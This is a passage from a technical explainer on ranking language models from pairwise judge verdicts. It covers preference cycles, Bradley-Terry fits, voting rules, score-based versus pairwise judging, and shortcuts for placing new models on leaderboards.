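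Versions of a model are rarely exact copies, and win rates can make small differences between them look large. Suppose A's developer also submits a version that is slightly worse than A on every prompt. It has the same win rates as A against B and C, but A beats it 100 to 0. A's average rises from 52.5 to 68.3 percent, and A takes first place from B. The maximal lottery still gives A 50 percent and the weaker version nothing. Khalaf and colleagues prove that adding weaker versions like this one leaves the other models' shares unchanged.

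*Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) examines voting rules using data from figure skating and public deliberation. It finds that the closer two candidates are to exact copies, the more likely it is that removing one leaves the result unchanged. The study does not test win rates between language models, where a slightly worse version can lose nearly every comparison.

Prompts can also be duplicated. Marris and colleagues handle this by treating a leaderboard as a game with three players, two of whom choose models and one a prompt. Duplicating a prompt does not change the resulting ratings. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* argues that such a method cannot give important tasks more weight. In the worked example, the 40 prompts of the first kind all produce the same verdicts, so the method would treat them as one prompt. The proportions of 40, 35 and 25 would no longer matter,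 even if they matched what users ask.

Uneven match-ups cause a different problem for the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A and B are compared ten times as often as each other pair, with win rates unchanged. The fit then has to nearly match that pair's win rate, so the predicted chance that A beats B rises from 48 to 63 percent, and the order changes from B, A, C to A, B, C. If C and A are compared ten times as often instead, the order is B, C, A. Hamilton and colleagues prove that, without transitivity, the ratings depend on how the comparisons are distributed across pairs.

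This happens only because the Bradley-Terry model is wrong for these data. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, show that if the model is correct, the estimated strengths approach the true ones even under very uneven designs, provided that the comparisons connect the AI models well enough. The error for a pair of AI models depends partly on the effective resistance between them, as in an electrical circuit where each comparison is a wire. The resistance is low when many short routes connect the pair, so two AI models can be ranked precisely even if they were never compared directly.

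The voting rules avoid the problem if they use win rates instead of raw counts, because extra comparisons then make a pair's win rate more precise without giving it more weight.

### Discarding the contradictions

Some researchers prefer to remove contradictory data before ranking the models. Huang, Sun and Yang, whose use of varied prompts came up earlier, tested this on MT-bench's 80 questions in eight categories:

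1. GPT-5.2 wrote four paraphrases of each question, which gave 50 prompts per category.
2. A judge compared every pair of 20 models on every prompt.
3. For each prompt, they counted the cycles of three and four models, including those that mix wins with ties.
4. They kept the 25 prompts in each category with the fewest cycles, repeatedly drew 20 of them at random, and fitted the Bradley-Terry model.

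Filtering raised the average rank correlation with Arena's leaderboard from 0.86 to 0.89 with GPT-5 as judge, and from 0.83 to 0.86 with Prometheus, a smaller open model. Simply counting wins without filtering reached 0.87 and 0.85, so filtering had only a small advantage over simply counting wins. On the humanities questions with GPT-5 as judge, filtering lowered the correlation from 0.91 to 0.88.

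The Bradley-Terry model also fitted better after filtering. Two of the eight categories judged by GPT-5 showed clear signs that the model was wrong before filtering, and none did afterwards. But the filter selects prompts with consistent verdicts, so it should improve the fit whether or not the discarded verdicts were mistaken.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph*, remove individual verdicts instead of whole prompts. To train language models, they have a judge compare several answers to the same question. Cycles appeared in 5.0 percent of four-answer sets with GPT-5.2 as judge and 8.2 percent with DeepSeek-V3.2. A quick procedure, much like the Kemeny rule, orders the answers to agree with as many verdicts as possible and discards the verdicts that disagree. Each answer's reward is its remaining wins minus its remaining losses. A 14-billion-parameter model trained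 this way scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, against 52.0 for the best alternative. Both figures have an uncertainty of about 1.1, so the difference could be noise.

Liu and colleagues assume that cycles come mainly from random errors by the judge. The assumption is plausible for a few answers to one question, although a judge that weighs several criteria can produce a cycle without any error. It is not safe for a whole win matrix. In the worked example, deleting the weakest link would discard 60 correct verdicts.

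Filtering can also change the mix of prompts. On the 35 prompts with the order B, C, A, the answers have qualities of 7, 6 and 5. Because these gaps are small, a fallible judge would contradict itself more often on these prompts than on most of the others. If the filter removed 21 of them, A would beat C by 40 to 39, and the cycle would disappear. A would then beat both rivals, but only because the filter had discarded many of the prompts on which A gives the worst answer.

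Khalaf and colleagues provide evidence that groups of real users disagree. They divided Chatbot Arena voters by language and measured how often two randomly chosen groups prefer different models. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, the groups differed 42 to 47 percent of the time. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash did much worse against Claude Opus 4 Thinking among English speakers than among groups writing in other languages. Other pairs showed less disagreement, and small groups add noise. But if such disagreement produces a cycle in the pooled votes, deleting verdicts until the cycle disappears overrides some voters without correcting any mistake.

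### More than one number per model

A statistical model can also represent cycles directly if it gives each competitor more than one number. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) starts with Bradley-Terry strengths and adds a log-odds correction for each pair. A correction of zero means the strengths fully explain the pair's results. Okahara and colleagues' model similarly keeps one score per competitor and adds a cyclic part, so it still produces a ranking.

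The blade-chest model instead describes each competitor by its attack and its defence. In the simplest version, each model has two numbers, and the log-odds that X beats Y are

x₁y₂ − x₂y₁

These numbers reproduce the worked example:

| Model | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| B | −1.07 | 0.62 |
| C | −1.07 | −0.41 |

For A against B, the log-odds are 1.00 × 0.62 − 0.00 × (−1.07) = 0.62, which is a win probability of 65 percent. The same formula gives 75 percent for B against C and 60 percent for C against A. The perfect fit is unremarkable, because six numbers can reproduce any three win rates between 0 and 100 percent. Such a model is useful only when it describes many pairs with relatively few numbers and predicts results for pairs that have not been compared.

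Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, generalise this approach. They put the log-odds for all pairs in a table and limit its overall complexity, without fixing in advance how many numbers each competitor needs. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which every entry is a difference between two strengths. Their method predicted results better than the Bradley-Terry model on matches from the computer game StarCraft II, where players choose among many strategies. In the version that predicted best, more than 70 percent of the trios violated stochastic transitivity. The method also did well on professional tennis, where transitivity largely held.

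However, the extra numbers do not put the models in order. Lee and Chen acknowledge that their model has no well-defined overall ranking, although one can still average each competitor's strength against a chosen group. The extra numbers also do not guarantee protection against copies. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* notes that someone can manipulate multi-dimensional Elo, a version of Elo that can represent cycles, by adding copies.

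Before using such a model, an evaluator can check whether one number per competitor is enough. Huang, Sun and Yang fitted Bradley-Terry strengths to some of their prompts and predicted the verdicts on others. With GPT-5 as judge and no filtering, the strengths predicted the new verdicts about as well as each pair's win rate on the first set of prompts. This gives no sign that the 20 models needed more than one number each, but the test is weak because win rates from a few dozen prompts are noisy.

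## Scoring each answer on a scale instead

An evaluator who finds a cycle could score the answers instead. In the worked example, the average scores are 7.10 for A, 6.15 for B and 5.30 for C. C ranks last even though it beats A on 60 of the 100 prompts, because it outscores A by a total of only 60 points on those prompts and trails by 240 on the other 40.

Ranking models by their average scores rules out cycles. A's average is 0.95 points above B's, and B's is 0.85 above C's, so A's must be 0.95 + 0.85 = 1.80 above C's. Win rates do not add up like this, so A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C.

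### Why a consistent order amounts to a score

Comparing models by their average score avoids cycles, and so does comparing them by another single number, such as the median or the share of answers above some level. Lumley and Gillen (2015), in *Characterising transitive two-sample tests*, proved that, under mild conditions, any test that compares two sets of measurements, such as the quality scores of two models, and always gives transitive results is equivalent to calculating one number from each set and comparing the two numbers.

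The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, a standard statistical method, isn't based on such a number. It estimates how often a random measurement from one sample is higher than a random measurement from the other. Efron's dice are compared in the same way, so the test can produce a cycle.

Lumley, in *Why there's no such thing as an ordinal test*, outlines the proof. With one standard way of filling in the third step, it goes as follows:

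1. Put two distributions of scores in the same group if the test cannot tell them apart, however much data it has.
2. Because the test is transitive, the groups form a single line from worst to best.
3. Label each group with a number that rises along the line. To do this, choose an endless list of reference distributions such that at least one lies between any two groups. A group gets 1/2 if it is above the first reference, another 1/4 if it is above the second, another 1/8 for the third, and so on. A higher group is above every reference that a lower group is above, plus at least one between them, so its total is larger.
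4. Comparing two samples now means comparing the numbers of their groups.

According to *A transitive test is a test for a univariate parameter* (2015), the third step is possible under four mild conditions: the test can compare every pair of distributions, its ordering is continuous, any distribution can change gradually into any other, and the line of groups is not too long. The simplest exception is a test that compares lower quartiles and uses upper quartiles only to break ties. It is transitive, but no single number can represent it for all possible distributions. The other exceptions are mathematical curiosities. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10 and a fixed number of prompts, even the quartile test reduces to one number, such as 1,000 times the lower quartile plus the upper quartile.

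A two-sample test ignores which answers belong to the same prompt. If we compare random answers from the worked example this way, A beats B 59 percent of the time, B beats C 61 percent and A beats C 73 percent, so the cycle disappears. The sign ordering does match answers by prompt, but the same argument applies to it if we replace each distribution with a model's full list of 100 scores. Apart from similar exceptions, a rule that orders all possible lists without cycles must reduce each list to one number.

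Choosing that number means deciding how large gains trade against small losses. *Rock, paper, scissors, Wilcoxon test* gives the example of a medical treatment that raises the median cost per patient, because someone has to pay for it, but lowers the average cost by preventing expensive complications. Whether it saves money depends on which figure matters. The worked example has the same problem:

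| Value of an answer | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its quality score | 7.10 | 6.15 | 5.30 | A, B, C |
| 1 if the quality is at least 6, otherwise 0 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.60 | B, A, C |
| Its quality score, but a 2 counts as −10 | 7.10 | 3.15 | 5.30 | A, C, B |

The second row suits a user who only needs acceptable answers, and the third suits a user for whom a very bad answer is dangerous. A ranks above C in every row because, for every level of quality, A has at least as many answers that reach it as C does. Statisticians call this stochastic ordering. *Ordinal data* (2025) argues that people who refuse to choose a scale can compare two samples only when this condition holds, and must leave most comparisons undecided. In the worked example, they could not rank B against A or C.

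Lumley concludes that no method can correctly weigh mixed results without information about their size. This is too strong for a user who only wants to know which of two models gives the better answer more often, since the win rate measures exactly that. But such a user has to accept that comparisons among three or more models may form a cycle.

### What a point is worth

Averaging also treats a point as worth the same on every prompt. If a point on the 60 prompts where C is better were worth more than four times as much as a point on the other 40, C would rank above A.

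In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no training method that learns only which answer is better can always find the model its developer would prefer. For example, if C's answers on the 40 prompts had a quality of 8 instead of 3, A would still win those prompts and lose the other 60, but C's average would be 7.30, above A's 7.10. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which model has the higher average.

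Whitfill and Slocum object to ordinary rating scales too, because a 5 out of 5 is not five times as good as a 1. Instead, they had five people state how much money they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took 6 to 10 percent longer than a simple choice. A simple choice records every preference as one win, but one labeller valued replacing a spreadsheet error message with a full answer at 6.34 and replacing an adequate answer with a slightly more formal one at only 0.13.

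A model trained on the payments predicted payments for new pairs with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained only on choices. The payments therefore contain information about the size of an improvement, though training on payments gives a model an advantage in predicting them. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to the person stating the amount.

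### How evenly judges use a scale

A judge may give equally good answers different scores. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automatic evaluators on the same questions and answers, professionally translated into 23 languages. Four were language models that gave scores from 1 to 5, and four were reward models, which are trained to output a numerical score. The language models' average scores varied by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. Scores were generally higher for languages with less text on the web.

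Pairwise tests did not reveal this problem. The evaluators generally picked the better of two answers more than 90 percent of the time, whatever the language. But when Zhou and colleagues accepted every answer above a fixed score, acceptance rates differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages. For example, one reward model scored the same undesirable answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, though it still ranked the better answer first in both languages.

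This is a serious problem for a safety filter with a fixed threshold, but less serious for ranking models on a fixed dataset. If every model answers the same Hindi prompts in Hindi, a judge that scores Hindi too high raises all their averages by about the same amount, and the order stays the same. The order could change if the models answered prompts in different mixes of languages, or if one model replied to Hindi prompts in English.

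Judges also use only part of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), preferred answers often scored above 8 out of 10, while two of the judges gave rejected answers an average between 7 and 8. Scores that bunch near the top produce many ties and make it hard to tell which of two good answers is better. In the same paper, when a judge scored the same answer ten times, at least one score in five differed from the most common one.

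### Which method is more reliable

Comparing two answers directly often reveals differences that don't show up in separate scores. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts both ways. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and 59.8 percent of the pairs tied. When it compared the answers directly, only 3.9 percent tied. With ties counted as half right, its agreement with the reference labels was 60.5 percent using scores and 80.6 percent using direct comparison.

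Many of the tied pairs contained a difference that the judge could detect. On 3,662 pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels favoured one answer, the direct comparison nearly always picked a winner, with 78.5 percent accuracy. Landesberg also measured the judge's improvement over random choices as a share of the improvement that perfect choices would bring. This share rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent, although 500 deliberately easy pairs inflate both figures.

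*PersEvalBench* (2026) found a similar pattern when judges assessed how well answers used what a user had said earlier. Scoring put the correct answer above a faulty one in 63.0 percent of pairs, tied them in 35.9 percent, and favoured the faulty one in only about 1 percent. Direct comparison was right in 89.0 percent of pairs. Counting each tie as half correct raises the result for scoring to 81 percent, which reduces the gap from 26 points to about 8.

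Direct comparison picks up small differences between answers, which is a weakness when those differences don't matter. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers that a judge had rejected, making them sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. This reversed about 35 percent of direct comparisons but only 9 percent of preferences that came from scores. When two answers followed formatting instructions equally well, scores tied 85 to 93 percent of the time, while direct comparisons tied 2 to 7 percent.

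A judge that gave every answer the same score would also resist these tricks, so a low reversal rate does not by itself show that scoring is better. Tripathi and colleagues ran a more convincing test, in which they made answers that broke one or more formatting instructions sound more assertive. Direct comparisons became much less accurate, especially when the answer had broken only one or two instructions, while scoring remained about as accurate. Assertive rewriting also moved low-ranked models up a pairwise leaderboard, and had less effect on a leaderboard that used scores. The judges were four models from the Llama and Qwen families, so newer judges may be less affected.

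*The Comparative Trap* (2024) suggests that stronger judges suffer less from this problem. On adversarial examples, where the worse answer is designed to look attractive, GPT-3.5-Turbo was right 52.4 percent of the time when scoring answers and at most 36.1 percent with ordinary pairwise prompts. For GPT-4o the figures were 87.8 and 85.9 percent. On another collection, GPT-4o was right 69.4 percent of the time when comparing answers directly and 52.3 percent when scoring them. Having the judge analyse each answer separately before comparing them raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on the adversarial examples to 54.2 percent.

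Scoring can also match experts better than direct comparison. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) tested 12 models as judges of replies to hateful messages. It measured their agreement with experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When Qwen 2.5 72B judged which of two replies to the same message was more coherent, kappa was 0.25 if it compared them directly and 0.35 if the winner was taken from its scores. For Mixtral 8×7B, the values were 0.07 and 0.34. However, the experts had only scored the replies, and about half the pairs tied on their scores, which favours a method that also produces many ties.

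So neither method is more reliable in general. Direct comparison seems better at detecting small but real differences, while scoring seems less affected by attractive style. Ties matter less when ranking whole models than when choosing between two answers, because an average over hundreds of prompts can separate models that tie on most of them.

### When a judge contradicts its own scores

Scoring and pairwise comparison often disagree, even with the same judge. Wang and colleagues compared judges' pairwise verdicts with their scores from 1 to 5. The two conflicted on 23.3 percent of pairs with Llama-3.1-70B as judge, 28.0 percent with GPT-4o and 36.7 percent with Llama-3.2-3B. These figures include pairs with equal scores but a pairwise winner, and pairs with different scores but no pairwise winner, so the judges reversed their preference on a smaller share of pairs.

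Much of the conflict comes from the coarse scale. Wang and colleagues had the judges score each answer out of 100, then averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one. Conflicts fell to 14.9 percent for Llama-3.1-70B and 22.6 percent for GPT-4o.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that two judges regularly picked winners even though their own scores for the two answers differed on average by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. The paper takes this as evidence that a forced choice exaggerates small differences. That may be right, but the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4, so the scale had little room to show a difference.

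### When average scores and win rates agree

If one model gives the better answer to every prompt, both methods put it first. They can also agree when the results are mixed, if the judge's errors depend on the size of the difference. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds for individual answers, so that each answer has a score r and the log-odds that the judge prefers X's answer to Y's are r_X − r_Y. Averaging over the prompts gives

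average log-odds of X over Y = average score of X − average score of Y

Zhang and Ranganath use this relationship to show that comparing average scores is the same as comparing the log-odds form of the win rate described earlier. This can rank models in a different order from the ordinary win rate.

In the worked example, suppose r is the quality score. The judge then picks the better answer 73 percent of the time when it is one point better, and 99.8 percent of the time when it is six points better. A beats B in 58 percent of comparisons, B beats C in 65 percent and A beats C in 56 percent. The order is A, B, C, which matches the order of the averages.

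A more accurate judge would bring back the cycle. C's answers are one point better than A's on 60 prompts. If the judge picks C on those prompts more than about 83 percent of the time, C wins more than half of all comparisons (0.60 × 0.83 ≈ 0.50). A perfect judge treats a one-point gap the same as a six-point gap. A judge that often misses small differences gives large gaps more weight, so the win rates follow the average scores more closely.

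Under the same assumption, Zhang and Ranganath prove that maximising the average score and maximising any form of win rate lead to the same best model. No model can do better on either measure than one that gives the highest-scoring answer to every prompt. This does not guarantee that the two measures rank imperfect models, such as A and C, in the same order.

In practice, the assumption may fail. Whitfill and Slocum point out that people would almost always prefer an answer with a spelling mistake corrected, and would also almost always prefer one with dangerous medical advice corrected, so the Bradley-Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally large. A dataset also usually has only one verdict per pair of answers, which is too few to estimate a probability. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) adds that even if the model holds for each user, votes from users with different tastes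 do not simply reveal the average of their scores.

### Several scores and Arrow's theorem

Cycles can return when an evaluator uses several scores, such as accuracy, speed and length, and counts each one as a vote. Gordienko and colleagues, who reported the cycle among GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 described earlier, found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU. But they searched up to 35,420 combinations of three models and three metrics per subject, drawn from 23 models and six metrics, so this result doesn't show that most comparisons are cyclic. In a separate test on smaller groups of models, using a slightly different set of metrics, the majority order was transitive in about 94 percent of cases.

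Combining the metrics into one weighted score would remove the cycles. But the evaluator would still have to decide how much accuracy a second of waiting time is worth.

Arrow's theorem, from 1950, shows why a better voting rule cannot avoid this difficulty entirely. With at least three models and two voters (which may be people, prompts or metrics), no rule can turn every possible set of rankings into a transitive overall ranking and also meet these three conditions:

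- If every voter ranks X above Y, the overall ranking does too.
- No single voter always decides the result.
- The order of X and Y depends only on how the voters rank those two, and not on any third model.

A majority vote on each pair meets all three conditions, but its results are not always transitive. Rules that always give a transitive ranking, such as average win rates or fitted Bradley-Terry strengths, usually break the third condition. In the worked example, if A and C are the only models, C beats A 60 to 40. Adding B changes the fitted order to B, A, C, which puts A above C even though no verdict between them has changed.

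The same thing happened when Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models by their average place on accuracy, speed and length. Adding one more model reversed the order of at least two of the original 15 in 44 of the 57 subjects. In world history, Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15, but faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5. Adding Llama-2 moved Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed without affecting GPT-3.5, and helped drop it from third place overall to fifth, just below GPT-3.5.

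A direct comparison is therefore the better guide for choosing between two models. In a single fitted list, adding a third model sometimes changes the order of the other two.

Average quality scores avoid this trade-off because Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings. A's average is 7.10 and C's is 5.30 whether or not B is on the list. This holds only if the judge scores each answer without seeing the others. Rescaling the scores to fit the best and worst models on the list could also make the averages depend on which models are included, because a new model might change the scale.

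## Adding a new model without comparing it with every other

Most developers don't need a full ranking. They use one model and replace it when a new one beats it. Suppose a developer is using A in the worked example. C beats A by 60 to 40 and replaces it. B then beats C by 75 to 25 and replaces it. But A beats B by 65 to 35, so the developer returns to A even though each new model beat the one it replaced.

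Developers rarely bring back an old model, but the cycle also affects which of several new models they keep. Suppose A, B and C arrive one at a time, and each is compared only with the model in use. The last to arrive always ends up in use, whatever the order, because it beats the winner of the first two.

A series of wins is therefore weak evidence that the newest model is better than the oldest. If the judge is consistent, the triangle inequality described earlier implies that after two successive wins, the newest model's win rate against the oldest is at least the sum of the two win rates minus 100 percent. For B against A, this minimum is 75 + 60 − 100 = 35 percent, which is B's actual win rate. Two wins at 55 percent guarantee only 10 percent, and the two win rates must add up to more than 150 percent to guarantee that the newest model beats the oldest.

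Noise makes this worse. If a developer tests on 100 prompts and adopts any candidate that wins more comparisons than it loses, they would adopt about three in ten candidates whose true win rate against the current model is 48 percent.

### Safeguards for successive replacement

One safeguard is to keep older versions as opponents. If their answers are stored, each old version requires only another 100 verdicts, or 200 if each pair is judged in both orders. When B arrives, the developer learns that it beats C but loses to A. This reveals the cycle, though it doesn't settle which model to use. All the verdicts should come from the same version of the judge, so a developer who changes the judge needs new verdicts on the old pairs.

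Another option is to measure each model's average win rate against a fixed, varied panel of opponents. A new model then replaces the current one only if its average is higher, so the sequence of replacements cannot loop. If A, B and C make up the panel, and each counts as 50 percent against itself, their averages are 51.7, 53.3 and 45.0 percent. C no longer replaces A, but B does, even though A beats B directly.

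Xu and colleagues take the idea of using varied opponents from game-playing AI. Developers tested StarCraft and Dota 2 systems in tournaments against many different opponents because, in a game with cycles, a system that does well against one opponent may still do badly against another.

Developers can also track a scalar measure alongside the win rate. In the example, replacing A with C lowers the average quality from 7.10 to 5.30, and the next two replacements only bring it back to 7.10. Developers should decide beforehand how large a drop would block a replacement. Otherwise they will be tempted to rely on whichever measure favours the new model.

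### One anchor or a panel

A leaderboard can add a new model with the fewest comparisons by testing it against a single anchor, also called a baseline. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of anchor matters. They ranked 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, using each model in turn as the anchor, and compared each ranking with the one from a full round robin. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.13 to 0.19 lower with the worst anchor than with the best, depending on which of five judges they used. For agreement with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, the gap was 0.18 to 0.31, at least as large as the effect of changing the judge.

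The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. OpenAI's o3, the strongest, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which all the others lose does little to help rank them. On average, two models got different verdicts against o3 on only 45 percent of prompts, compared with 61 percent against o3 Mini, the best anchor. If one model does better than another on 55 percent of the prompts where their verdicts differ, Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a one-sided sign test needs 617 such prompts to detect the difference. With o3 as the anchor, that requires about 1,370 prompts in total.

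They recommend choosing an anchor of middling strength and checking it first on a small sample, since ten prompts were enough to identify the least informative anchors. With three models or fewer, they advise comparing every pair, which takes no more pairings than comparing each model with an outside anchor. If a new method has one natural baseline, such as the method it improves on, they advise comparing everything with the new method and drawing no conclusions about other pairs.

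Don-Yehiya and colleagues assume that win rates are roughly transitive once hundreds of verdicts are averaged. The win rates in the worked example are not transitive, and no choice of anchor helps.

Comparing a new model with a panel of anchor models makes its score depend less on any one opponent. *JP-TL-Bench* (Lin and Lensenmayer, 2026) uses 20 anchors to test translation between Japanese and English. Lin and Lensenmayer chose them from nearly 200 models so that their win rates ran from about 2 to 96 percent in fairly even steps. They then fixed the anchors' translations and the results of comparing them with each other. A new candidate translates 70 texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash compares each translation with all 20 stored ones. The resulting 1,400 judgements cost about 7 dollars.

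The score comes from a Bradley-Terry fit to the frozen verdicts and those of one candidate. If d is the candidate's strength minus the average strength of all 21 models, the score is

10 / (1 + e^−d)

Each fit includes only one candidate, so adding or removing other candidates never changes its score, as it could on a leaderboard that fits all models together.

The score still depends on the panel, the judge and the code. Lin and Lensenmayer number the versions of their panel and warn that scores from different major versions are not directly comparable. A panel also becomes less useful as models improve. On translation into Japanese, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro both beat the anchors about 97 percent of the time and score 9.99, so the panel can't tell which is better. Candidates are never compared with each other, so if the panel contained only B, A would score far above C even though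 C beats A.

### Predicting the human ranking

A new model usually has no human votes at first. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, estimate where it would stand in a human ranking from a model judge's verdicts alone. They first fit Bradley-Terry strengths θ to old human votes. They then use the judge's verdicts on the same old models to learn how the judge differs from people, by assuming that its log-odds of preferring X to Y are

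c(θ_X − θ_Y) + b(X's answer) − b(Y's answer)

Here c is the judge's sensitivity to differences that people care about, and b is its bias towards features such as length or formatting. The new model's estimated strength is the value that best explains its results with c and b fixed. Suppose c is 0.5 and the biases cancel out. If the judge prefers the new model to an old one 60 percent of the time, the log-odds are 0.41, so the difference in human strength is 0.81 and people should prefer the new model about 69 percent of the time.

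On Chatbot Arena data, this method estimated strengths more accurately than the alternatives tested. It assumes that human preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, which excludes cycles, and that the judge treats the new model as it treated the old ones. A judge that favours models from its own company could violate the second assumption, unless the measured features of the answers capture that preference. More verdicts from the judge cannot remove the uncertainty in the human votes.

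### Swiss-style matching

An evaluator can choose each opponent based on the results so far, instead of fixing the opponents in advance. In a Swiss-system chess tournament, players meet opponents with similar results. Xu and colleagues adapt this system to place a new model among M others with about log₂(M) pairings, each covering the whole dataset.

Suppose 16 models already have Bradley-Terry strengths, with number 1 the strongest. Since log₂(16) = 4, the new model gets four opponents, the first chosen at random. After each pairing, the method fits all the strengths again and picks the next opponent, which is the model closest in strength to the new one that it has not yet been paired with. In the table below, neighbouring models differ by 0.2 in strength, and the small changes to the old models' strengths are ignored.

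| Pairing | Opponent | New model's win rate | Estimated place afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number 11 (random) | 69% | 7.0 |
| 2 | Number 7 | 60% | 5.9 |
| 3 | Number 6 | 52% | 5.8 |
| 4 | Number 5 | 47% | 5.7 |

The new model goes between the models ranked fifth and sixth after four pairings instead of 16. Ranking all 16 models this way takes 46 pairings, compared with 120 for a round robin.

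In Xu and colleagues' tests on random subsets of their 20 models, this method agreed with Chatbot Arena almost as well as the round robin did, and better than AlpacaEval's single baseline. But their win matrix contained no cycles, so the tests don't show how well the method works when there are some. The method assumes that models can be ranked on a single scale of strength, so that a new model's result against the model ranked 11th is a good guide to which opponents to try next.

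Other leaderboards use similar shortcuts. In *Auto-Arena* (2024), a model joining a list of nine faced four opponents with similar ratings. *Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a live leaderboard that places new models by binary search. A new model is first compared with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. After that, the site mostly pairs models with similar ratings and gives extra weight to those with few comparisons.

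One wrong result early in a binary search can put a new model in the wrong half of the list. Later comparisons can correct its rating, but pairing models mainly with their neighbours leaves few comparisons between models far apart in the ranking, where an upset would be most surprising.

### Sorting with a sequential test

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues rank a whole list of models with standard sorting algorithms. Whenever the algorithm has to compare two models, it runs the sequential test described earlier and uses the result. Merge sort, for example, splits the list into small groups, sorts them and merges the sorted groups. For 16 models, it needs at most 49 of the 120 possible pairings.

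They tested this on three collections of stored preferences, keeping only models for which every pair had data. In the table, agreement is the average win rate of the higher-placed model over the lower-placed one. The upper bound is the agreement of an order that places the winner of every pair above the loser, which may be impossible when there are cycles.

| Collection | Models | Judgements used | Agreement, quicksort | Agreement, Bradley-Terry on all data | Upper bound |
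|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| PPE | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% | 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% | 75.2% |

Sorting used about 7 to 22 percent of the judgements and lost little agreement. The losses are larger as a share of the gain over a random order, which already agrees 50 percent of the time. On LMArena, sorting beat a random order by 11.0 points, compared with 12.6 for the Bradley-Terry model.

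The method needs fewer judgements partly because it sets a separate error limit for each pair, and allows more errors where a decision would take many judgements or the models seem nearly equal. With the same 5 percent limit for every pair, quicksort used 15.0 percent of the judgements on LMArena, 29.7 percent on PPE and 11.5 percent on UltraFeedback. The looser limits make sense if the goal is overall agreement, but not if it is to find out which of two leading models is better.

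Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also took the top ten models in each collection and searched all orders for the one with the highest agreement. Kendall's tau between that order and the result of merge sort was 0.91 on LMArena and UltraFeedback but only 0.51 on PPE, which has about 78 votes per pair. Merge sort put ten of the 45 PPE pairs in the wrong order, and nine of those ten were among the 23 pairs with no statistically significant winner. The low correlation therefore seems to come mostly from too little data rather than from the sorting.

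A complete ranking can look more certain than it is. With the same number of judgements, a method that ranks only the pairs whose order it can prove settled none of the pairs on LMArena, 0.6 percent on PPE and 36.6 percent on UltraFeedback. It left so many unsettled partly because it spreads its judgements over all pairs, but the results also show how much of a sorted list can rest on inference.

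### Why sorting hides a cycle

Merge sort compares two of the models A, B and C, then compares the winner with the third. The order it returns depends on which pair it compares first.

| First comparison | Second comparison | Final order | Comparison it skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | C beats A | C, A, B | B beats C, 75 to 25 |
| B beats C | A beats B | A, B, C | C beats A, 60 to 40 |
| C beats A | B beats C | B, C, A | A beats B, 65 to 35 |

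A sorting algorithm saves comparisons by assuming that preferences are transitive. If model A beats B and B beats C, it infers that A beats C without comparing them. If C in fact beats A, the three models form a cycle, and any two of the results imply the opposite of the third. The algorithm therefore always skips the comparison that would reveal the cycle, even with perfect verdicts and unlimited prompts.

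Swiss-style matching has the same weakness. If A and B are already on the list, C gets only one opponent, chosen at random. C ranks first if that opponent is A and last if it is B.

The proof that limits sorting errors does not require transitivity. But when the preferences contain a cycle, it only limits the chance that the result differs from what the same algorithm would return with perfect verdicts. All three orders in the table above meet that standard.

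### Which comparisons to add

In a sorted list, each model has beaten the one directly below it, since the algorithm could not have inferred that result. The wins therefore form a chain from top to bottom, and any win by a lower model over a higher one completes a cycle. To rule out cycles entirely, an evaluator has to compare every pair. With a smaller budget, some comparisons are more useful than others:

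- Compare each model with the one two places below it. For 16 models, this takes at most 14 extra pairings and checks every group of three neighbours for a cycle.
- Compare all the leading models with one another. For the top four, this takes at most six pairings, and it covers the part of the ranking that most readers care about.
- Compare a new model with every version that it might replace, and with at least one much stronger and one much weaker model.
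- Choose some of the remaining pairs at random. If 30 random pairs contain no reversal, probably fewer than one in ten of the unchecked pairs do.

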